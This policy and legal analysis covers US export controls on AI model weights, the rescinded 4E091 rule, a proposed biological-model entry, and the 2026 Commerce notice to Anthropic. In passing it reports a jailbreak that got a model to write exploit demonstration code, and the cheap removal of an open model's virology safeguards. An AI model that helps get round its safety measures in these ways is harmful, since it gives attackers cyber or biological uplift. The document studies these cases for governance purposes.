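N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. For each piece, the computer uses about 2N operations to make a prediction and 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. In a language model, a piece of data is a token, roughly a word or part of a word. Training a model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

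BIS included a rule to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's output. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that model was also unpublished, the developer had to count its training operations as well. For example, if a developer trained a new model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from its own private model, which took 7 × 10^25 to train, the total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, and 4E091 would have covered the new model.

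Exporters needed a license to send covered weights to any destination, and BIS would review license applications for most countries with a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights could permanently keep the model's full abilities, and that a single leak would be hard to contain because anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers.

The rules were much looser for the United States' allies. Under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, companies based in the United States or 18 other listed places, including Canada, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a license if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. The exception also covered these companies' sites in many other countries, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign engineer employed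 by a US or allied company could also work with the weights without a license.

BIS imposed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, but it extended the entry to foreign companies that trained closed models abroad on certain equipment covered by the EAR. It reasoned that such equipment was necessary for training above the threshold, and that many foreign developers used equipment made with US technology.

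### Open weights and the moving threshold

The largest gap in 4E091, for anyone worried about biological weapons, was its exclusion of published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said this followed its general practice, but also gave reasons specific to AI. No open-weight model was then known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. BIS judged that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study a model's safety, and small companies could build products, such as translation tools, that the leading developers had not made.

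That was a reasonable judgment about the open models of January 2025, but the exclusion would have applied even if later models proved it wrong. A US developer that trained a far more powerful model could have avoided the license requirement by publishing the weights. BIS said only that the government would keep monitoring the risk.

The exclusion also let a company train a published model further and keep the result private without coming under 4E091, provided the further training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a separate, moving threshold, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) Dangerous changes can require far less computing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's March 2024 *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* cites an experiment in which MIT researchers spent only $200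 on computing to remove a 70-billion-parameter open model's safeguards against answering virology questions.

The moving threshold depended on the best published model. BIS would estimate how many operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match that model's score on a set of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. Exporters could classify their own models using guidance from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS for a ruling.

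Comparing closed models with published ones is sensible for general ability, but it can give the wrong result in biology. If Model D, the Chinese open model, had the highest average score on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, a closed US model trained with less computing power than Model D would be exempt even if it were much better at designing viruses. A biological entry could still compare closed models with published ones, but it should do so on biological tasks.

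Even at full strength, 4E091 would have done little about any of the four example models:

| Model | Effect of 4E091 |
|---|---|
| A, the university's design tool | None, because it used far too little computing power |
| B, the closed general model | A license to send the weights to most countries, if the model was above both thresholds; no effect on ordinary customers |
| C, awaiting open release | The same as for B until the developer posted the weights, then none |
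| D, the Chinese open model | None, because the weights were public |

### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive," and that it had told its staff not to enforce it. Many companies then treated the rule as no longer in effect.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concludes that the 2025 rule remained in effect because Commerce had started but not finished rescinding it. The decision also treats the non-enforcement policy as a new rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. Because the 2025 rule had not changed, a company that exported covered weights without a license was relying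 on Commerce's promise not to enforce it.

In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a draft that would rescind parts of the 2025 rule, according to the bureau's published plan. BIS withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (March 14, 2026). The eCFR still showed the full text of 4E091 on August 12.

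The 4E091 entry is almost certainly no longer in force. In its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the 2025 rule, which it said the government had never enforced. Those regulations included 4E091, and the new rule amends the part of the EAR that contains the control list. The change took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

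BIS still has the authority to control model weights after the rescission of 4E091, because no court struck the entry down and Congress did not amend ECRA to forbid such controls. BIS could write a new entry at any time, but it would have to explain why a narrower control on biological models avoids the faults that Commerce found in 4E091.

### Earlier rules on biotechnology

BIS has already used section 4817 for biological software. In November 2020 it proposed the control on DNA-synthesizer software that became ECCN 2D352. It published the final rule in October 2021, after taking comments and after the Australia Group adopted a matching control. BIS was concerned that someone with the software and a suitable machine could make a pathogen or toxin without acquiring any controlled genetic material.

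That concern also applies to Model A, because a biological design tool could let its user obtain a dangerous sequence without getting a sample. The 2021 rule is also a good procedural example, since BIS won international support before the control took effect. But the entry depends on a listed machine, which is much easier to define than a dangerous model.

The second rule came out in January 2025, the same week as 4E091. BIS listed certain advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells, and certain mass spectrometers, which can identify proteins. It did so partly because these instruments produce large amounts of high-quality biological data suitable for developing AI models and biological design tools. This reason depends on a long chain of events, in which the instrument produces data, a developer trains a model on the data, and someone uses the model for harm.

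BIS would need fewer steps of reasoning to justify a control on the model itself than a control on cytometers. But a license requirement for open weights would apply directly to publication, whereas a laboratory that can't buy a cytometer can still read and publish what it likes. The 2025 rule therefore supports BIS's view that AI can turn biological data into a security risk, but it gives little help with controlling publication, the hardest part of a weights entry.

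### Choosing a threshold

BIS used computing power in 4E091 because it is a fair proxy for general ability and because developers decide how much to use before training begins, so they can find out whether they will need a license without waiting for test results. But the measure works badly for biological design tools, which can be small and still very good at one thing.

These rough figures use BIS's formula. Those for Model A are invented.

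| Model | Weights | Pieces of training data | Operations | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 83,000 times |
| Evo, a genome model | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 7,900 times |
| GPT-3, a 2020 language model | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 320 times |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 46 times |

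Scientists have used the Evo family to write genomes for working bacteriophages, yet even its largest model is far below 4E091's threshold of 10^26 operations. A model the size of the original Evo would need about 2.4 quadrillion pieces of training data to reach that threshold, 8,000 times as much as Evo had. It is odd that the threshold leaves these models out, because BIS warned in its explanation of the 2025 rule that a model trained on biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons.

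Lowering the threshold for every model doesn't work either. If BIS set it at 10^22 operations to include Evo, it would also include GPT-3 and practically every useful language model since. President Biden tried to solve this in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, by setting two thresholds for reporting to the government, 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered Evo 2 but not the original Evo. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that Evo was also too small to meet the order's separate definition of a "dual-use foundation model," which required at least tens of billions of parameters.

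BIS could instead base the control on training data, for example by covering any model trained on a substantial number of sequences from viruses that infect people. The developer knows what data it used, BIS could check the developer's records, and the rule would work for small models. However, the same sequences are essential for designing vaccines, and most are in public databases. A general-purpose model could also learn a great deal about viruses from scientific papers without using many sequences.

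A developer that leaves dangerous data out of training, as Evo's did, can't be sure that others will leave it out too. According to the Johns Hopkins center, less than a month after Evo's release someone had trained it further on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses aren't known to cause disease, and scientists use them to deliver gene therapies, so this was probably useful work. But the method would be much the same for a dangerous virus, given enough data. A rule based on training data would have exempted the original release and applied only to whoever added the missing sequences.

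The remaining option is to test what the model can do. The Johns Hopkins center proposed that the government concentrate on two abilities. The first is substantially accelerating or simplifying efforts to bring back a virus with pandemic potential that is extinct or exists only in laboratories and repositories. The second is substantially enabling, accelerating or simplifying the creation of "new or enhanced biological constructs that could start pandemics".

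These criteria describe the harm itself and leave out most of biology. A model that helped someone make ricin, for example, would meet neither, because ricin can't spread from person to person. That is a gap if the aim is to prevent every biological weapon, but it is defensible if BIS wants to restrict publication only where the damage could be worst. The word "substantially" is the weak point because existing tests can't measure uplift precisely. The center said in 2024 that it knew of no published study of how much tools like Evo would help someone design a weapon.

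The center also wanted any export control to be narrow. It acknowledged that vaccine developers may need models with dangerous abilities, and asked the government to consider whether similar models would be available from sources it couldn't control. The center wanted the government to have the option ready, but wrote that it was "not suggesting that the DOC [Department of Commerce] should impose export controls" on such models "today".

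That advice is now almost three years old. The center relied partly on the null results for 2023 language models, which are weak evidence about current ones. Its proposal to prepare a control is more defensible now than its judgment that none was yet needed. But it would be a mistake to cite the center as endorsing a control on any current model.

### Drafting a biological entry

Each measure is useful for a different purpose. Computing power and training data can tell a developer in advance that officials may want to look at its model, and a test of ability can decide whether the model needs a license. An entry that used all three might read:

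> 1E3XX "Parameters" of an artificial intelligence model that BIS has tested and named in a supplement to this part because the model makes it substantially easier to:
>
> a. Recreate a virus that could cause a pandemic and is extinct or survives only in laboratories or repositories; or
>
> b. Create a new or modified biological agent that could cause a pandemic.
>
> Note 1: BIS will test the model without its safeguards and compare it with published models and tools.
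>
> Note 2: This entry also covers a model derived from a named model, unless the developer shows BIS that the derived model lacks the abilities in a. and b.
>
> Note 3: A developer must give BIS 60 days' notice before publishing the parameters of a model that it trained with 10^26 or more operations, or mainly on data from viruses that infect humans. This entry covers the model during those 60 days unless BIS clears the model sooner.

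The number is invented, but it follows the list's numbering system.

The most important choice is to have BIS name the controlled models rather than have developers classify their own. Exporters can reasonably classify their products when the test is a processor's speed, but a university laboratory can't be expected to know whether its model makes a pandemic virus "substantially easier" to create. If it had to guess, it might stop publishing harmless work. However, malicious people could use a public list to learn which models to steal. BIS could reduce that risk by informing the developer privately first, but everyone else who held a copy would need to know eventually.

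Note 1 replaces 4E091's moving threshold with a comparison limited to biology. If a foreign developer published a model as good as Model C at the listed tasks, BIS would have to remove Model C from the supplement. Note 2 covers altered copies, but it heavily burdens a small company that has adapted a named model for a use such as customer service. BIS could exempt uses that keep the weights on a secure server.

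Note 3 is the most intrusive part because it would make many laboratories that study human viruses wait up to two months to post a harmless model. Without it, a developer could publish a model before BIS had tested it, and the control would come too late. The 60-day period is a guess. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three weeks, but SecureBio has experience with language models, and BIS would need different specialists to test a design tool.

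To control published weights, BIS would also have to add an exception for ECCN 1E3XX to section 734.7, like the one for gun files, and make a matching change to section 734.8. It made neither change for ECCN 4E091 because it had decided not to control open models.

BIS could control public release of the weights without copying 4E091's worldwide license requirement. A public download page is open to people in every country, so an unrestricted release would need a license even if BIS required one for only a single destination. BIS could therefore let developers send the weights privately to most allied countries without a license, as it already does for some biological technology. It could attach security conditions like those for 4E091, so that a vaccine laboratory in Germany could use a named model but not post it publicly.

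Under this draft, Model A's laboratory would have to notify BIS if it had trained the model mainly on human viruses. If BIS named the model, the foreign students might need licenses to keep working on it, unless BIS exempted them as it exempted many employees under 4E091. Model B's company could keep serving customers over the internet but would need a license to move the weights to some countries.

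For Model D, listing would mostly affect copies in the United States, and people could still download the weights from servers abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. A download page in California is a poor chokepoint if the same file is available in China.

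The entry could matter most for Model C, and BIS has a month to act. It could issue an interim final rule in that time if the departments agreed and the White House reviewed the text quickly. If the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Note 3 would then delay the release while officials tested it. However, BIS would be writing a rule for a whole field to stop the release of one model's weights, and it would have to change the exclusion for published information without first hearing from the researchers who rely on it.

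## The June 2026 notice to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic became the first company to receive an is-informed notice about an AI model. The notice covered a closed model, like Model B, and officials were worried about cyberattacks, not biology. Commerce could also use this method for a biological model. The notice raised the question of whether a company exports a closed model when someone abroad types a question into it.

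### From release to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards against hacking and questions about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyberdefense. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

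Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees and had no end date. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, lost access too, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

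After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios.

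Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented an Anthropic customer against the government, describes the terms. Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter doesn't define a breach or promise Anthropic a hearing.

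Anthropic also announced that it would give the government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before broad release. Commerce had therefore obtained something close to pre-release testing from one company without writing a rule. In September Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### The dispute about the jailbreak

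Both sides agree that the episode began with a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a reluctant last resort.

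Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and says the government had provided only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

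Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position. The government has not published a technical case. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the behavior in Amazon's report, not everything a skilled attacker might have achieved with the technique.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick sent the notice, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

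Some observers suspected that Commerce was motivated by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That ruling concerned a different department and measure, so it doesn't show why Commerce acted. The suspicion would have been easier to dismiss if Commerce had published its evidence or a standard for other companies' models.

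### Two legal grounds for a worldwide ban

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, which have different weaknesses. According to Mayer Brown, they were the interim controls on emerging technology in section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and the military-intelligence rule in section 744.22(b) of the EAR.

Section 4817 can support a control on exports to every country, but only for technologies that its interagency process has already identified. Nothing public indicates that this process had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. BIS's 2018 request for comments on artificial intelligence didn't amount to such a finding.

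Section 744.22(b) doesn't require that process, but it protects against a much narrower danger: use by, or diversion to, the military intelligence services of China, Russia and a few other countries. The government can reasonably rely on the word "diversion", because a license requirement for China alone might not stop a Chinese intelligence officer from opening an account through a company in Singapore. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the risk some factual basis, but calls the section's use against every foreign person unprecedented.

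The diversion argument doesn't apply to everyone the notice covered. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office in California is not a diversion risk just because she is Canadian. The section also refers to "specific exports", and a requirement that covers every foreign person in the world is hard to call specific. The notice has to satisfy at least one of its two grounds completely, so citing both doesn't make up for the defects in each.

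On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed section 4817's interagency and public notice process, and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

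Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said at a House hearing in July that the notice rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. He also said that is-informed letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications.

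Kessler was probably right about letters under section 744.22(b), which does not mention interagency approval. But his answer weakens the case for relying on section 4817. If the departments did not review the decision, Commerce would need to point to an earlier interagency finding, and Kessler is not reported to have named one.

### Whether remote use is an export

When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model runs on a server and sends her the text of its answer, but never the weights. Commerce evidently considered such remote use an export of the model. Its June 26 letter said that Anthropic no longer needed a license to "export" Mythos 5 to the approved organizations, and Anthropic responded by restoring their access without sending them the weights.

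BIS had taken a different view of cloud computing for years. BIS (2009) advised that the service of letting customers run programs on a company's computers was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality either. In 2011 BIS advised that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licenses for its foreign IT administrators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains.

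The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned the situation most like using a chatbot, in which customers used a program's full functions online without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even if the user was a foreign government and the program was encryption software that would otherwise have needed a license. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

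That qualification matters for AI because an AI company's model supplies the substance of the answer, and the company can screen it. In the 2009 case, customers supplied the data and the provider couldn't see what they were running. The opinions are therefore good evidence that a customer's use doesn't export the model, but poor evidence that no answer can ever be an export. If Fable 5 gave a user abroad an unpublished method for producing a controlled item, that method might need a license. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the notice named the models and didn't identify particular answers or the controlled items they would help make.

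For foreign nationals inside the United States, the issue is whether access counts as a "release". A 2016 BIS rule explained that a release must reveal the technology, so seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough, and neither is "theoretical or potential access". Harvard Law Review argues that a user who doesn't see the weights, architecture or source code hasn't received a release of the model. The notice had a much stronger legal basis for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

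Harvard Law Review also compares remote use to receiving object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code, with difficulty. The article argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make receiving object code a deemed export, the possibility of learning about a model from its answers shouldn't make remote use one. This argument helps only against the domestic half of the notice, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For the customer in Toronto, a simpler and better argument is that nobody sent her the model.

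Commerce would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. If a rival can reproduce a model's abilities by collecting enough answers, giving it access might slowly transfer the technology.

Distillation is a real danger, but it supports a narrower control. A distilled model has its own weights and may copy only some of the original's abilities. Distillation also takes a large, organized effort, whereas most customers ask questions for ordinary reasons without training a model. Commerce could cite the risk of distillation against a customer sending millions of systematic questions. To cite it against a Canadian programmer fixing a bug, Commerce would have to treat the possibility of distillation as a release. That possibility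 is very close to "potential access", which BIS said was not a release.

Remote use of a closed model probably does not export the model under the present rules. A court might still defer to Commerce on national security, or the government might find a stronger argument than it has made in public. But the notice reversed an approach the cloud industry had relied on for 17 years, and Lutnick's letter reportedly didn't explain why.

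### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered explicitly giving BIS this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, as did a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. The House bill has not become law, and Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act* shows it still in that committee in June 2026.

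The bill, Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item "through a network connection" from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition doesn't require the user to be abroad, so it could cover a foreign student in Boston who uses a model on a server in Virginia.

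The bill would add remote access to the list of things BIS can regulate, and to section 4813(a)(15), the provision on notifying people that they need a license. If it passed, Commerce could send a notice like the one to Anthropic without claiming that a chat is an export. Commerce would still have to meet the conditions in its own regulations, or change them.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence of that, though not very strong. One chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

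In January 2026, BIS required companies seeking certain chip licenses to list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries, and to have the chips' recipient screen out prohibited users, according to the Federal Register. Because BIS attaches these conditions to a license for a physical export, it can restrict remote use without calling it an export. This method can't restrict remote use of Model B, which runs on servers its developer already has in the United States, so there is no chip export to license.

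### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged the notice in a lawsuit filed in Washington on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion's software relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that it could never win back what it lost to competitors during the shutdown.

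Legion argued that the notice exceeded the government's power under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute. It also alleged that the notice violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the notice and planned to seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

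The ECRA claim looks the strongest, because both legal grounds fit poorly and there is doubt about remote use. The procedural claim would have been harder, because ECRA exempts BIS from many of the usual procedural requirements. The sanctions claim may have been irrelevant, since Lutnick reportedly relied on ECRA and the EAR.

No court ruled on these questions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Future lawsuits could easily end without a ruling too, because a notice does most of its damage in the first few days and Commerce can end a lawsuit by withdrawing the notice before a judge rules.

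### A similar notice about biology

If someone found a way around Model B's biological safeguards and officials wanted the company to turn the model off until it fixed them, Commerce would have a better legal basis than it had in June. Section 744.4(b) applies to biological weapons activities anywhere in the world, so BIS wouldn't have to stretch a rule about a few countries' intelligence services into a worldwide ban. It would still have to identify specific exports, though, and assume that remote use is an export.

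BIS could avoid the second problem by sending Model B's company a section 744.6 notice about a particular suspect laboratory. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned that the section could apply to a cloud provider that knowingly helped a biological weapons program, even though the service was not subject to the EAR. But a notice about one laboratory wouldn't justify cutting off hundreds of millions of other users.

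The dispute about remote use doesn't arise for Model C, because anyone who downloads the weights receives the model itself. The main obstacle becomes the exclusion for published information, which the Anthropic notice didn't test. That exclusion doesn't seem to have protected Fable 5, because the public received the model's answers while Anthropic kept the weights private, though Harvard Law Review suggests that it might have applied because so many people used the model. A developer that posts its weights has a far better claim to the exclusion.

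The June 30 settlement is also a poor template for open weights. Anthropic got its models back by adding a classifier, watching for misuse and promising to report it. Model C's developer could do none of that for downloaded copies, so Commerce could negotiate only about steps before release, such as testing the model or switching to a weaker version.

If foreign students had written most of Model A's code, a notice to its university might lock out the people who understood it best. When Anthropic's foreign employees lost access for two weeks, the company had other staff who could work on the fix. The university could at least try to rely on the fundamental-research exclusion, which wasn't available to a company selling access to a proprietary model. The notice would not affect Model D, just as the June notice left Kimi K2.7 in use.

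Commerce may not need to send another notice to influence a release. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and it states that it does not create mandatory licensing. But according to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers who stay out now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to approved customers after a government request, and there is no public sign that it received a notice. Model C's developer might well delay its release for the same reason, even if it had good legal grounds to go ahead.

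## Free speech and statutory limits on licensing publication

Suppose BIS listed dangerous biological models and narrowed the exclusion for published information to match. A developer that wanted to post its weights could still argue that the license requirement violates the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. The argument has three premises:

1. Publishing weights is speech.
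2. Requiring a license to publish them is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban or permission requirement that applies to speech before it is made.
3. The requirement fails the test that courts apply to such a restraint.

The argument fails if any premise is false. The developer could also rely on a limit in ECRA that protects "informational materials" whether or not weights are speech.

### The main cases

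None of the leading cases concerns model weights, so lawyers argue from rulings on encryption software, files for 3D-printing guns, and a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

| Case | What the court decided | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. The Progressive* (federal trial court, Wisconsin, 1979) | Temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work | The government dropped the case, and the article appeared |
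| *Karn* (federal trial court, Washington, D.C., 1996) | Assumed that encryption source code is speech, but upheld a license requirement for exporting it on a disk | An appeals court sent the case back, and it ended without a ruling on speech |
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Held that encryption source code is speech and the license requirement an unlawful prior restraint | The court withdrew the opinion, which is not precedent |
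| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Held that the First Amendment protects source code, subject to intermediate scrutiny | Binding in four states, including Ohio and Michigan |
| *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Treated code that programmers exchange as speech, but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs | Binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
| *Defense Distributed v. State* (Fifth Circuit, 2016) | Refused to suspend export licensing of gun files during the lawsuit; did not decide whether they are speech | The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the parties settled |
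| *Defense Distributed v. New Jersey* (Third Circuit, 2026) | Held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code | Binding in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware; the company has asked the Supreme Court to review it |

An appeals court's ruling binds only the trial courts in its region, so the result could depend on where a developer sues. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where many AI companies are based, and *Bernstein* would have bound judges there if the court had not withdrawn it.

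Of these cases, *Bernstein* most resembles a dispute about weights because it concerned the EAR's own license requirement for posting code. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the State Department at first refused to let him share the program or the paper describing it. Two of the three appeals judges found that source code, the version programmers write and read, is expressive because cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The case never reached a final ruling on appeal because the government let Bernstein post his work before the court could rehear it.

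In *Karn*, the State Department let an engineer export a cryptography textbook without a license but required one for a disk containing the source code printed in the book. The judge accepted this distinction because the government was concerned with what the code could do on a computer, not the ideas in it.

The newest ruling is the least favorable to developers. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all code is speech. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) rejected this, holding that a court must examine five things:

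- the technical nature of the code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

Defense Distributed lost because it didn't explain in its complaint what its files do and had declined an offer to add the missing details, so the ruling doesn't establish that gun files are outside the First Amendment. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech. New Jersey had chosen not to respond, but it filed its opposition on November 25 after the justices asked for a response, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). As of December 2, the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

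### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the best-known case against the premise. He compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't read the weights, which are a long list of numbers. He argues that people use weights to make a computer do something, not to communicate with each other.

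Rozenshtein also answers the objection that weights are speech because researchers can learn from them. He cites law professor Orin Kerr's observation that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, every object would be speech, since every object conveys information about itself. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that distributing weights is conduct.

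Under the Third Circuit's test, this argument would probably succeed against a developer that only posted a file for others to run. The court compared functional code to aeronautical charts, which are full of information but which other courts have treated as products, like a compass. Weights are similar because users rely on them to produce a result and rarely study the numbers.

Comparing model weights to object code, a program's executable form, does not settle whether weights are protected speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the two are similar and say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. But the court expressed no opinion on object code, because it had no evidence about how people use it. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit treated both source and object code as speech when one programmer shares them with another. A developer in New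 York, which is in the Second Circuit, could argue that posting weights for other researchers is the same kind of exchange.

A better argument for protection depends on how people use a model. The government can't ban a video game, even though nobody reads its object code either, because players have a right to the experience it creates. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could similarly violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, but he answers that most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. That answer works reasonably well for Model C, whose developer could offer the model online without releasing the weights. It is weaker for Model A, because a university laboratory may have no such service, and other scientists need the weights to check and adapt its work.

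This argument also requires that users have a right to receive a model's answers. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that nobody has a speech right to receive them, because models have no intentions and so their answers are not speech. Mark and Scher are more persuasive on this point. They note that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda, whose authors may have no First Amendment rights. They also argue that people who use a model to write something are speaking through a tool, as they would with a paintbrush, even if the result isn't quite what they intended.

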